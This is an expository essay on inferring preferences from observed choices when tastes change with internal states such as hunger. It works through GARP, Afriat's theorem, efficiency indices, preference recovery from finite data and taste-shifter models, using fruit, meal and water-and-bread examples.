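# Inferring preferences from choices when preferences vary with internal state

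## What does it mean to infer preferences from choices, and what is an internal state?

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what an agent wants by observing what it picks. Economists do this with shopping records, biologists with animals that choose between sources of food, and computer scientists with recorded sequences of actions. Their classical methods assume that the agent's preferences stay the same while the observer collects the data. This may be roughly true when a household chooses between brands of flour over a month, but it usually isn't for choices about food, drink, rest, company or medicine, because their value to an agent depends on its condition at the time.

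### One choice from a fruit bowl

Suppose a host offers Ana an apple, a banana and an orange, and she takes the apple. The three fruits are her *menu*, the set of alternatives available to her at that moment. The theory supposes that her choice reflects a *preference relation*, a ranking of alternatives by how good they are for her. Theorists write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y", and x ≻ y when x is strictly better. They nearly always require the ranking to be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the orange, she also prefers the apple to the orange. A *utility function* represents the same ranking with numbers, so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y.

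To *rationalise* Ana's choices is to find a preference relation or utility function under which everything she took was a best item on its menu. This is easy for a single choice. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank three fruits, and two of them put the apple on top. Those two rankings differ only in how they order the banana and the orange. Economists call this partial *identification*, because the choice narrows the possible rankings but leaves more than one. If the host now offers just the banana and the orange and Ana takes the banana, only one ranking remains, and identification is full. Strictly, identification concerns what a kind of data could settle even in unlimited supply. If nobody ever offers Ana a menu without the apple, observing a thousand more choices from the full bowl will not separate the two rankings. If she had later taken the banana from a menu of apple and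 banana, no strict ranking would rationalise both that choice and her choice of the apple from the full bowl.

When someone takes an apple, the choice alone doesn't show whether they preferred it or were indifferent and picked it on a whim. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, suggested testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one of the options. If the person is indifferent, they should choose whichever option has the bonus. He admitted that this partly begs the question, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. He still preferred it to asking people how they feel, because he wanted the evidence for a preference to come, at least in principle, from decisions rather than introspection.

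A larger difficulty is saying what Ana chose. The essay *Objects of revealed preference* points out that someone who takes an apple over a banana may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may like to take whatever is on the left. If an analyst includes every such detail in the description, no alternative occurs twice, and one choice gives no evidence about another. Economists usually describe the alternatives coarsely instead and assume that the remaining details make no difference. The essay calls this untenable as a way of finding out what people truly value, but offers no good solution.

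Hunger raises the same dilemma. If the analyst treats an apple eaten hungry and an apple eaten full as one alternative, its place in the ranking may change with hunger. Treating them as two alternatives avoids this, but then nobody can make an immediate choice between them, since nobody is hungry and full at once.

### Why economists started from choices

Economists before the twentieth century largely thought that utility was a quantity of pleasure and that preferences followed from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how they abandoned this view. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with comparisons of better and worse. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and argued for excluding measurable utility, though they still thought of preferences as something in the mind. In 1938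 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. He thought three postulates about a consumer's behaviour were a sufficient foundation, and in a passage Wong quotes, he claimed that the resulting theory contained everything in the older analysis.

Inferring preferences from choices is attractive because an observer can record prices, incomes and purchases, but not pleasure. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* also describes a practical aim, which was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better or worse off. Suppose prices change between Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday a shopper could still afford Monday's basket but buys a different one. Then Tuesday's basket must be at least as good for her as Monday's, so the price change has not hurt her. This inference holds only if her tastes are the same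 on both days. If she caught a cold overnight and swapped salad for soup, her purchase shows that soup suits her when she has a cold, but not that she is doing as well as she was on Monday.

In the standard history, as Hands summarises it, psychology entered the theory of consumer choice in the 1870s, left it in the late 1930s, and may now be returning. Most economists never fully followed Samuelson in removing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a psychological reading of preference currently seems to dominate in economics, though many economists have taken preferences to be no more than patterns in choice. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson defended the usefulness of "as if" descriptions with the example of a ball rolling down an inclined plane. Physicists can make predictions by describing the ball as if it were minimising a certain quantity, although the ball has no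 goal. Changing tastes are a problem on either reading, because even an "as if" description predicts the next choice only if the agent continues to behave as if maximising the same thing.

### Order and distance

A utility function is *ordinal* when only the order of its numbers has meaning. Suppose an analyst has established that Ana ranks apple over banana over orange. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. With ordinal utility, it makes no sense to ask whether Ana's preference for the apple over the banana is stronger than her preference for the banana over the orange.

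Such questions have answers if utility is *cardinal*, and the usual way to measure cardinal utility is to offer gambles. We set the ends of the scale at u(apple) = 1 and u(orange) = 0, then offer Ana a choice between a banana for certain and a lottery that yields the apple with probability p and the orange otherwise. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p to her. We raise p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, then u(banana) = 0.8, and the step from orange to banana is four times the step from banana to apple. The end points are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Any function a·u(x) + b with a > 0 would serve equally well and give the same ratio between the two steps.

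The extra meaning requires the extra assumptions that Ana understands the probabilities and weighs outcomes by them, and that her liking for fruit does not change while the analyst searches for the right p.

### Three things that go by the name of state

Writers on choice use "state" and "context" for at least three different things, and the same word can mean opposite things in neighbouring literatures.

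An *internal state* is a condition of the agent that changes how it ranks the same alternatives. Hunger, health and mood are the usual examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions blood sugar, which varies with feeding, and hormone levels, which vary with sexual behaviour, while noting that people can often resist such influences. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, write *state-dependent utility* as u(c,s), where c is what the person consumes and s is a "state" that fixes her tastes. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare says it is obvious that preferences change over time, but that economics does not typically emphasise this.

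In the theory of choice under uncertainty, a *state of the world* is one of the ways things may turn out. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. "Good" and "rotten" are the states of the world, and the consequence of each act depends on the state. For example, breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. The state doesn't affect how much the cook likes omelets.

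Savage's vocabulary can be confusing, though. He remarks that one might call the *consequences* "states of the person", and he lists health among them. In his scheme, illness is something that may happen to you and that you rank against other things that may happen. In u(c,s), illness can be the condition you are in when you do the ranking. Hunger can also change category over time. For somebody deciding in the morning whether to pack a sandwich, hunger at noon is an uncertain fact about the world, like whether the egg is rotten, but once noon comes it is an internal state.

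*Context* covers features of the choice situation other than the alternative itself, such as the wording of the offer, the default, or the rest of the menu. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a guest who takes a mango from a basket with many mangoes and a single apple, but takes an apple when there are equal numbers of each. Her appetite may be the same on both occasions, but taking the last piece of a fruit is impolite, so she leaves the apple when there is only one. An observer can usually record context, such as the contents of the basket, but cannot see her hunger. The border between context and internal state is not perfectly clean. Loewenstein and colleagues, for example, let their state variable *s* include peer pressure, which most people would call a feature of the situation.

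### A diner who goes round in a circle

Schuck-Paim and colleagues also supply the example that shows most simply what an internal state does to the inference. A diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner. Immediately after dinner she prefers ice cream to coffee, and a few minutes later coffee to lamb. An analyst who writes down the choices without the times needs a utility function with

u(lamb) > u(ice cream) > u(coffee) > u(lamb),

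and no such function exists. Yet nobody calls the diner irrational. As Schuck-Paim and colleagues put it, all parties accept that consistency matters only while the state of the chooser and the properties of the options stay constant.

A preference cycle is a real problem for someone who holds all the preferences at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until her money runs out. Savage wrote that when he caught himself with three preferences of this kind, he felt uncomfortable, as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to reverse one of them. The diner has no need to reverse any of hers, because she never holds all three at the same time. If someone reads them back to her later,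 she can stand by each as right for its moment.

A state-dependent utility function describes her without strain. Numbers such as these will do:

| | Before dinner | Just after dinner | A few minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each column is an ordinary transitive ranking, and the diner moves from column to column during the meal. Her "preferences" can mean either the ranking in her current column, which changes twice, or the whole table, the function u(x,s), which stays the same.

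The numbers in the table can be compared only within a column. Her choices would be the same if every number under "before dinner" were ten times as large, so they cannot show that lamb before dinner was worth more to her than coffee afterwards. Many other tables also fit her choices. Each column has six possible strict rankings, and a single comparison rules out three of them. Over three columns, that leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of rankings consistent with everything she did.

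### The problem in formulas

At occasion t the agent is in state s_t, faces a menu A_t, and takes an item x_t such that

u(x_t, s_t) ≥ u(y, s_t) for every y in A_t.

The analyst wants to infer the function u(x,s), which describes how the agent ranks items in each state and how that ranking changes with the state. The record contains the menus and the items chosen, but often not the state s_t.

An analyst who knows the state in which each choice was made can sort the choices by state and treat each group as if it came from a separate person with fixed tastes. This leaves fewer choices in each group, and in the diner's case each group has only one.

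When the record leaves the state out, the analyst sees a mixture. Loewenstein and colleagues retell an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to pick a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who were hungry when they chose, and who would receive the snack at an hour when they could expect to be hungry again, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy one. Among those who had just eaten, and who would receive it straight after lunch, the figure was 26 per cent. Now imagine an analyst who gets both groups in equal numbers, with no note of who was hungry. In general the share that analyst sees is

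P(x) = Σ_s π(s) P(x | s),

where π(s) is the proportion of choices made in state s. Here that comes to 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 26 = 52 per cent, which describes neither group. The same 52 per cent would appear if hunger made no difference at all and slightly more than half the staff simply liked crisps and chocolate better than fruit.

An animal's internal state is even easier to overlook than a person's. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn them through repeated trials. Schuck-Paim and colleagues warn that animals trained on different menus may eat different amounts during training and so reach the test in different states, even though the experimenter changed only the menu.

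If s stays constant, u(x,s) reduces to u(x), and the analyst faces the problem Samuelson set out to solve. For that problem, we can say exactly which records of choice a utility function can rationalise.

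## How many choices does it take to identify a utility function?

Suppose a shopper's tastes never change, so all her purchases reflect one utility function u(x). An analyst can learn almost nothing about u from a single purchase, and the number needed to identify it depends on what the analyst assumes about it.

### One purchase of water and bread

Water costs 1 a unit, bread costs 2, and the shopper has 10 to spend. She spends it all on 2 units of water and 4 of bread. We write a bundle as (a, b), where a is the amount of water and b the amount of bread, so she has chosen (2, 4). Each of the four functions below rationalises this purchase, but they represent very different preferences. The last column shows what a shopper with each function would buy if water cost 2 and bread cost 1, with the same budget.

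| Utility function | The shopper it describes | Purchase at prices 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a^0.2 · b^0.8 | Spends a fifth of her budget on water and the rest on bread, whatever the prices | (1, 8) |
| min(2a, b) | Wants two units of bread with each unit of water, and has no use for a surplus of either | (2.5, 5) |
| a + 2b | Will always swap two units of water for one of bread | (0, 10) |
| A constant | Does not care what she gets | Anything |

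The third function fits because (2, 4) ties with every other bundle that uses up the budget at the original prices. Bread costs twice as much as water and is worth twice as much to this shopper, so all these bundles give her a utility of 10. At the new prices they are no longer tied, and she buys only bread.

The fourth function, complete indifference, fits every possible purchase, so it predicts nothing. Economists usually exclude it by assuming *local nonsatiation*: arbitrarily close to any bundle, there is another that the shopper likes better. A shopper who always prefers more of everything satisfies this assumption. Any shopper who satisfies it spends her whole budget, because if she had money left over, she could afford a slightly better bundle nearby.

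### A second purchase that contradicts the first

Now suppose the prices actually change to 2 and 1, and she buys (4, 2), which again costs 10. None of the first three functions predicted this, and a more sophisticated fourth would not help. On the first day, (4, 2) would have cost 4 + 4 = 8, leaving her 2 to improve on it, so (2, 4) must be strictly better for her than (4, 2). On the second day, (2, 4) would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning (4, 2) must be strictly better than (2, 4).

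The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids contradictions of this kind. Let p_i be the prices at purchase i, x_i the bundle she bought, and p_i·x_j the cost of bundle x_j at those prices. If p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i, she could afford x_j when she chose x_i, and economists call x_i *revealed preferred* to x_j. If p_i·x_j < p_i·x_i, so that she would have had money left over, x_i is *strictly* revealed preferred. GARP then requires that

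if x_1 is revealed preferred to x_2, x_2 to x_3, and so on down to x_m, then x_m is not strictly revealed preferred to x_1.

A chain may return to its start if every link is an exact tie in cost, because she may be indifferent between all the bundles in it. The axiom covers chains of any length. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, note that Samuelson thought his original axiom, which covers only pairs of bundles, was enough to recover a utility function. Hendrik Houthakker later added the missing conditions for longer chains.

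The water and bread purchases violate GARP with a chain of two observations, the shortest possible. An analyst who assumes fixed tastes has to attribute the violation to error, though a change of taste between the two days would explain it just as well.

### Afriat's theorem

Any shopper who maximises a locally nonsatiated utility function satisfies GARP, by the argument just given for two bundles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that a finite record of purchases which satisfies GARP always has a utility function that rationalises it. As Fostel and colleagues present the theorem, four statements about such a record are equivalent:

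1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalises it.
2. It satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers φ_i and positive numbers λ_i, one pair for each purchase, such that φ_j ≤ φ_i + λ_i · p_i·(x_j − x_i) for every i and j.
4. Some continuous, concave, piecewise-linear utility function that increases in every good rationalises it.

The inequalities in the third statement are the *Afriat inequalities*. We can read φ_i as the utility of bundle x_i and λ_i as the utility of one more unit of money at purchase i. The term p_i·(x_j − x_i) is how much more x_j would have cost than x_i at that purchase. φ_j can exceed φ_i by at most this extra cost, converted into utility at the rate λ_i. If x_j would have been cheaper, the extra cost is negative, so φ_j must be lower than φ_i.

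For the purchases (2, 4) and (4, 2), the extra cost is −2 in both directions, so the inequalities are φ_2 ≤ φ_1 − 2λ_1 and φ_1 ≤ φ_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Suppose instead that on the second day she had bought (1, 8), as the first function in the table predicts. That bundle would have cost 17 on the first day, which is 7 too much, while (2, 4) would still have cost 8 on the second. The inequalities are now

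φ_2 ≤ φ_1 + 7λ_1 and φ_1 ≤ φ_2 − 2λ_2,

and one solution is λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, φ_1 = 10, φ_2 = 12. To turn these numbers into a utility function, the analyst writes down one linear function per purchase, φ_i + λ_i · p_i·(x − x_i), and takes the lowest of them at each bundle. Here the two linear functions are a + 2b and 2a + b + 2, so

u(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b + 2).

This function works because no bundle she could afford on either day has a higher utility than the one she bought. It gives 10 to (2, 4) and 12 to (1, 8). Every bundle she could afford on the first day has a + 2b ≤ 10, so none has a utility above 10. Every bundle she could afford on the second day has 2a + b ≤ 10, so none has a utility above 12. The general proof has the same two steps. Within the budget of purchase i, the linear function for that purchase never rises above φ_i, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other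 linear function falls below φ_i at the bundle she bought.

We still have to show that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. In the simple case, where no bundle costs exactly as much as the one she bought in its place, the proof by Fostel and colleagues builds the solution one purchase at a time. For at least one purchase, she could not have afforded any of the other bundles in the record. Otherwise, we could step from each purchase to a bundle that was cheaper at the time, and since the record is finite, we would eventually return to a bundle already visited, which would violate GARP. We set that purchase aside and solve the inequalities for the others. Then we bring it back, with a φ low enough to stay within the ceilings that the other purchases place on it, and a λ high enough that the ceilings it places on them do not bind. Exact ties need more care, but the principle is the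 same. A computer can check GARP in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of purchases.

The theorem implies that if any locally nonsatiated utility function rationalises the record, a concave one does too. So no finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets can show that a shopper's utility function is not concave. Nor can it show that the function is discontinuous or that she doesn't prefer more of each good.

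The constructed function may not be the shopper's own. In the example, φ_2 could be any number from 12 to 17. With φ_2 = 12, the bundle (0, 6) has a utility of 8 and is worse than (2, 4). With φ_2 = 17, the function becomes min(a + 2b, 2a + b + 7), and (0, 6) has a utility of 12 and is better than (2, 4). Both functions rationalise both purchases, but only the second implies that she would trade (2, 4) for six units of bread.

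The analyst learns even less when each chosen bundle was unaffordable on the day she bought the other. Suppose she had only 7 to spend on the second day and bought (1, 5). The bundle (2, 4) would have cost 8 that day, and (1, 5) would have cost 11 on the first day, so she never turned down either bundle for the other. Fostel and colleagues show that for any record of this kind, however long, the analyst can solve the inequalities with the utilities of the chosen bundles in any order.

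### How badly do the purchases fail?

GARP is an all-or-nothing test, and the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) describes violations as very common in purchase data. Varian argued in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* that a test for "almost optimizing behavior" is more useful in many applications. The most common measure is *Afriat's efficiency index*, also called the critical cost-efficiency index.

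To compute the index, we shrink every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Then x_i counts as revealed preferred to x_j only if p_i·x_j ≤ e · p_i·x_i, and as strictly revealed preferred only if the inequality is strict. Lowering e removes comparisons and therefore violations. The index is the highest e at which no violation remains. In the water and bread example, the bundle she passed up cost 8 out of 10 on both days. At e = 0.9 the shrunken budget is 9, which is still more than the rejected bundle cost, so the violation remains. At e = 0.8 the shrunken budget is 8, exactly the cost of the rejected bundle. Neither comparison is strict any longer, so GARP holds and the index is 0.8.

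The number has a meaning in money. One minus the index is the share of her spending that we must allow the shopper to waste at each purchase if we are still to count her as approximately maximising utility, as Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2020), in *Are consumers rational?*, explain. Here is a utility function that shows the waste:

u(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b).

This utility function gives both (2, 4) and (4, 2) a utility of 8. On the first day she paid 10 for (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost 8, and on the second day she paid 10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost 8. By this function, she wasted 2 of the 10 she spent each day, or a fifth. No locally nonsatiated function can bring the larger of the two wastes below a fifth, because one of the bundles must be at least as good as the other, and it cost only 8 on the day she paid 10 for the other one.

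Afriat first applied this idea to firms, where an inefficient producer spends more than its output requires. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) argues for interpreting the index the same way for consumers, who are inefficient when they spend more than they need to for the utility they attain. The index depends only on the worst purchase. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) makes this explicit by defining the index through the largest share of a budget wasted in any period. A shopper who makes one bad purchase in fifty can score as low as one who makes twenty. Other measures give each purchase its own fraction, or count how many purchases an analyst must drop before the rest satisfy GARP, but these are harder to compute.

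Economists disagree on how high the index must be to call someone rational. According to Cherchye and colleagues, Varian once suggested 0.95 and admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. Choi and co-authors used 0.90 because most of the random purchases they simulated for their experiment scored lower, and other papers use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. A fixed threshold is hard to defend because a careless shopper's score depends on the budgets she faces. If the budgets barely cross, almost anyone scores close to 1.

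Cherchye and colleagues propose comparing each shopper's choices with shuffled versions of them. They keep the prices and budgets fixed but reassign the proportions in which she bought the goods from one budget to another. If she picks her proportions at random, without regard to prices, every arrangement is equally likely. In their illustration, nine purchases have a nearly perfect index of 0.984, but 2.49 per cent of the 362,880 possible arrangements score at least as high. The analyst can therefore reject random choice at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

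Our shopper does poorly by this standard. If she had swapped the two days' proportions of bread and water, she would have chosen (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5). Each bundle would have cost 12.5 at the prices on the day she bought the other, so GARP would hold and the index would be 1. Her actual choices are the worse of the two possible arrangements. With only two arrangements, though, no result could have been strong evidence against random choice.

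Passing a revealed-preference test can be as uninformative as narrowly failing one. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare ten grocery trips that satisfy every revealed-preference condition to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They ask how many purchases it takes to detect, with a given probability, a shopper whose behaviour is at least some distance ε from anything a utility function could produce.

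Gauthier and colleagues show that a finite number of purchases is enough to detect a consumer whose demand is far from rational, if prices and incomes are drawn at random and her demand is smooth. Smooth means that a small change in prices never causes more than a proportionate change in what she buys. With enough purchases, any smooth pattern of demand that fits the record must be close to her true pattern on average, including at prices the analyst never saw. If her true pattern is far from rational, every smooth pattern that fits is too, and she fails the test. To use the result, an analyst must know in advance how sharply demand can respond to prices. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to determine, and describe their theorems mainly as proof of what finite data could establish.

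### Closing in on an indifference curve

If the purchases do satisfy GARP, observing more of them will narrow down the shopper's *indifference curves*, the sets of bundles she likes equally well. In 1982 Hal Varian showed how to compute bounds on these curves from a finite record of purchases, as the water and bread example illustrates.

The first purchase, (2, 4) at prices 1 and 2, sets a lower limit on how much bread would make up for losing one unit of water, but no upper limit. She could have bought (1, 4.5), which also costs 10, and chose (2, 4) instead. With one less unit of water, she would therefore need at least 4.5 units of bread in total to be no worse off. If her utility is min(2a, b), no amount of bread would be enough, because she cannot use the extra bread without the water.

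The consistent second purchase, (1, 8) at prices 2 and 1, sets an upper limit. She chose it when (2, 4) was cheaper, so 8 units of bread are more than enough, and the amount she needs lies between 4.5 and 8. This purchase also rules out min(2a, b). If she has 8 to spend on a third day at the second day's prices and buys (0.8, 6.4), the upper limit falls to 6.4, because (2, 4) would also have cost 8 and (1, 6.4) has slightly more water than the bundle she chose. The function a^0.2 · b^0.8 fits all three purchases and gives an amount of about 4.76, but other functions that fit them give different amounts.

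Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, shows how wide such bounds can be. He reanalysed a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians chose between packages of investment to repair streams, forests and bird populations after years of acid rain. He assumed little more than that people prefer more of each good thing and have diminishing returns, and he allowed small errors where a household's choices conflicted. Under these assumptions, the average household's willingness to pay for one set of improvements was between 44 and 210 dollars. A standard statistical model of the same choices gives a single figure of 49 dollars, but much of that apparent precision comes from assuming a particular formula for utility and a particular distribution of errors.

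### From bounds to a single preference

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) gives conditions under which the bounds eventually narrow to a single preference. In the experiment it considers, Alice offers Bob a series of pairs of alternatives, and he takes one from each pair. Bob cannot say that he is indifferent, so each choice shows only that the alternative he took was at least as good as the other. At every stage, Alice selects a preference that fits all his choices so far. She wants her selections to approach Bob's true preference over all alternatives, including those she never offered him.

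The central condition is *local strictness*, which requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, some x′ close to x is strictly better than some y′ close to y. This excludes complete indifference and preferences with a "thick" region of alternatives that Bob likes equally well. The items Alice asks about must also come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and she must eventually ask about every pair of these items.

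These two conditions are still not enough, as an example in the same paper shows. Let the alternatives be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let Bob always prefer the larger. Alice offers him many pairs, but never one that includes 0. A rival utility function starts at 1 when x = 0, drops in a straight line to 0 at x = 1/k, and then climbs back to 1 at x = 1. If 1/k is smaller than every number Alice has offered, all of Bob's choices lie on the climbing part, so the rival fits them. When Alice offers smaller numbers, a larger k restores the fit. As k grows, the rivals converge to a preference on which 0 is as good as every other number, although Bob ranks 0 last.

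Each rival in this sequence is locally strict, but the preference they converge to is not. Chambers and colleagues therefore require Alice's set of candidate preferences to be *closed*, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of candidates. For bundles of goods, she can achieve this by considering only preferences that strictly favour having more of everything and that satisfy a mild form of transitivity. Under these conditions, every sequence of preferences that fits Bob's choices converges to the same limit, which is Bob's own preference if he has one in the set. Andreu Mas-Colell proved a similar result in 1978 for purchases from budgets, under different conditions.

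If Bob also sometimes makes mistakes, Alice can draw pairs at random and select the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Her selection still converges to his true preference, provided that he is more likely to follow it than go against it in every pair where he is not indifferent, and that the probability of drawing a pair where he is indifferent is zero. Alice does not need to know how often he errs or on which pairs, but his true preference must stay the same throughout.

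The result is about the limit, so it does not give a number of choices after which Alice can stop. No such number exists for a general preference over infinitely many alternatives.

### From a preference to a utility function

Even complete knowledge of Bob's preference would not determine his utility function, because every function that preserves the order represents the same preference. An analyst can pick one by convention, but under a bad convention the chosen utility functions can fail to converge even when the data make the estimated preferences converge.

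Suppose Bob prefers more money to less, and Alice has learned this perfectly. At stage k of the experiment, she writes his utility for an amount x as 1 + x/k. Each of these functions represents his preference correctly because it increases with x. But as k grows, they converge to the constant 1, which represents complete indifference rather than Bob's preference for more money. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) construct a case of this kind for agents who maximise expected utility, and show that it can happen even if the analyst keeps the overall size of the functions fixed. They conclude that proving a utility representation is unique does not by itself guarantee that it can be recovered from finite data.

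Chambers and colleagues address this problem by considering alternatives that pay out lotteries over amounts of money, depending on which state of the world occurs. Everyone can agree that a higher payment in every state is better, so part of the preference is known before the experiment begins. They also set the utility of the lowest amount to 0 and of the highest to 1. If the amounts run from 0 to 1, this turns each of Alice's functions 1 + x/k into x, so the sequence can no longer flatten. With these two requirements, they prove that whenever the recovered preferences converge to the agent's own, the utility functions converge as well. The theorem covers expected utility and several models of agents who are unwilling to commit to a single set of probabilities.

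### Why lotteries leave only the scale and the origin open

The fruit example used gambles to measure the differences in utility between an apple, a banana and an orange. The method rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It assumes that an agent's ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous. It also assumes *independence*, meaning that if she prefers lottery L to lottery M, she still prefers L's side when each is mixed with any third lottery in the same proportions. Under these assumptions, each prize can be assigned a utility v such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Any other function w whose expected value ranks lotteries the same way has the form w = αv + β with α > 0.

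The proof of this second part is short. Let B be the best prize and W the worst, with B strictly better. For each prize x there is exactly one probability p(x) at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p(x) and W otherwise. If v represents her ranking by expected utility, then

v(x) = p(x) · v(B) + (1 − p(x)) · v(W) = v(W) + p(x) · [v(B) − v(W)].

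Her choices determine the probability p(x), so it does not depend on which utility function the analyst uses. Once the analyst picks values for v(W) and v(B), the utility of every other prize follows. The value of v(W) sets the origin of the scale, and the difference v(B) − v(W) sets its unit.

In the fruit example, Ana's utilities were 1 for the apple, 0.8 for the banana and 0 for the orange. Squaring them gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which ranks the fruits in the same order and would be an equally good utility function if she only chose between fruits. But it is wrong for ranking lotteries by expected utility, because it implies that she is indifferent between a banana and a 64 per cent chance of the apple, with the orange otherwise. She is actually indifferent when the chance of the apple is 80 per cent.

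*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers et al.) fixes the origin and the unit by requiring the utilities to sum to zero and their squares to sum to one. Ana's utilities then become roughly 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80.

Assuming expected utility also reduces the number of choices needed, because an analyst can apply what she learns about a few lotteries to all the others. Independence makes the indifference curves between lotteries straight and parallel, so their slope in one small region is the same as their slope everywhere else. Chambers and colleagues point out that Alice could ask only about lotteries in such a region and still recover Bob's preference over every lottery.

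For Ana's three fruits, the analyst has only one number to find, the banana's utility. The analyst offers her a choice between a banana and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of an apple and an orange otherwise. She takes the banana, so its utility is at least 0.5. She still takes the banana when the chance of the apple rises to 75 per cent, but takes the lottery at 87.5 per cent, so the utility is between 0.75 and 0.875. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten choices find the utility to within a thousandth. With n prizes, once the analyst knows the best and the worst, there are n − 2 utilities to find, which takes about 10 · (n − 2) choices at the same precision. This count assumes that Ana makes no mistakes. If she absent-mindedly takes the lottery at the first question, all later questions test values below 0.5, and the search will end near 0.5 even if she answers them all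 correctly.

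## If tastes may change between choices, can any behaviour be explained?

The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) violated GARP, but her purchases make sense if she was fond of bread on the first day and had gone off it by the second. Changes in taste can explain any two purchases, or any thousand, so a theory that lets utility change freely between dates rules nothing out. Even a theory that allows only a narrow kind of change, such as a change in the taste for a single good, can usually explain any finite record of purchases.

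### A change of taste for one good

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write a shopper's utility at date t as

u(q, α_t) = v(q) + α_t · q_1,

where q is the bundle she buys and q_1 is the quantity of the one good for which her taste changes. The base utility function v stays the same throughout. The number α_t is a *taste shifter*. It raises or lowers the good's marginal utility, which is the extra utility she gets from one more unit. In a shop with twenty goods, the rates at which she would trade the other nineteen for each other never change.

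A taste shifter has the same effect on her purchases as a change in price. A shopper normally buys each good up to the point where its marginal utility equals its price times λ_t, the utility of one more unit of money. For the good with the taste shifter, this means that

(marginal utility of good 1 under v) + α_t = λ_t · p_1t.

Moving α_t to the other side gives

marginal utility of good 1 under v = λ_t · (p_1t − α_t/λ_t).

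This is the condition for a shopper whose tastes never change but who faces the price p_1t − α_t/λ_t, which Adams and colleagues call the good's *virtual price*. When she likes the good less, α_t is negative and the virtual price is above the market price. They therefore describe an anti-smoking campaign as a "taste-tax" on tobacco.

In the water and bread example, suppose her taste for bread changes on the second day, when bread costs 1 and water costs 2. Let π be the virtual price of bread that day. At virtual prices, the bundle she bought, (4, 2), costs 8 + 2π, and the bundle she passed up, (2, 4), costs 4 + 4π. If π is greater than 2, (2, 4) costs more than (4, 2), so her second purchase no longer reveals that she preferred (4, 2), and the GARP failure disappears.

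With π = 3, for instance, this base utility function works:

v(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + 3b − 6).

If λ is 1 on both days, the taste shifter on the second day is 1 − 3 = −2, so her utility that day is v(a, b) − 2b, which equals min(a, 2a + b − 6). On the first day, (2, 4) has a utility of 10 and (4, 2) has 8. On the second day, (4, 2) has 4 and (2, 4) has 2. On each day, the bundle she bought gives her at least as much utility as any other she could afford.

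The required change is large, because what she would pay for a unit of bread must have fallen by more than 1, the whole market price of bread on the second day. The purchases also don't show that her taste for bread changed. The violation also disappears if the virtual price of water on the second day was below 1, against a market price of 2. In that case she likes bread as much as before but has become keener on water.

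### Why one changing taste is usually enough

Adams and colleagues prove that if the quantity of the chosen good is different at every date, some base utility function and some series of taste shifters rationalise the shopper's entire record, regardless of prices and what else the shopper bought.

To prove this, we raise the virtual price of bread at each date until any bundle with less bread is cheaper than one with more. Each bundle is then revealed preferred to all those with less bread and to none with more. A chain of revealed preferences can only run from more bread to less, so it never returns to its start, and GARP holds at the virtual prices. Afriat's theorem then gives the base utility function.

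In this construction, the shopper's base tastes rank all her purchases by how much bread they contain, and whenever she bought little bread, it was because she had lost her appetite for it. The theorem guarantees that some explanation based on changing tastes fits the record, but that explanation can be as implausible as this one.

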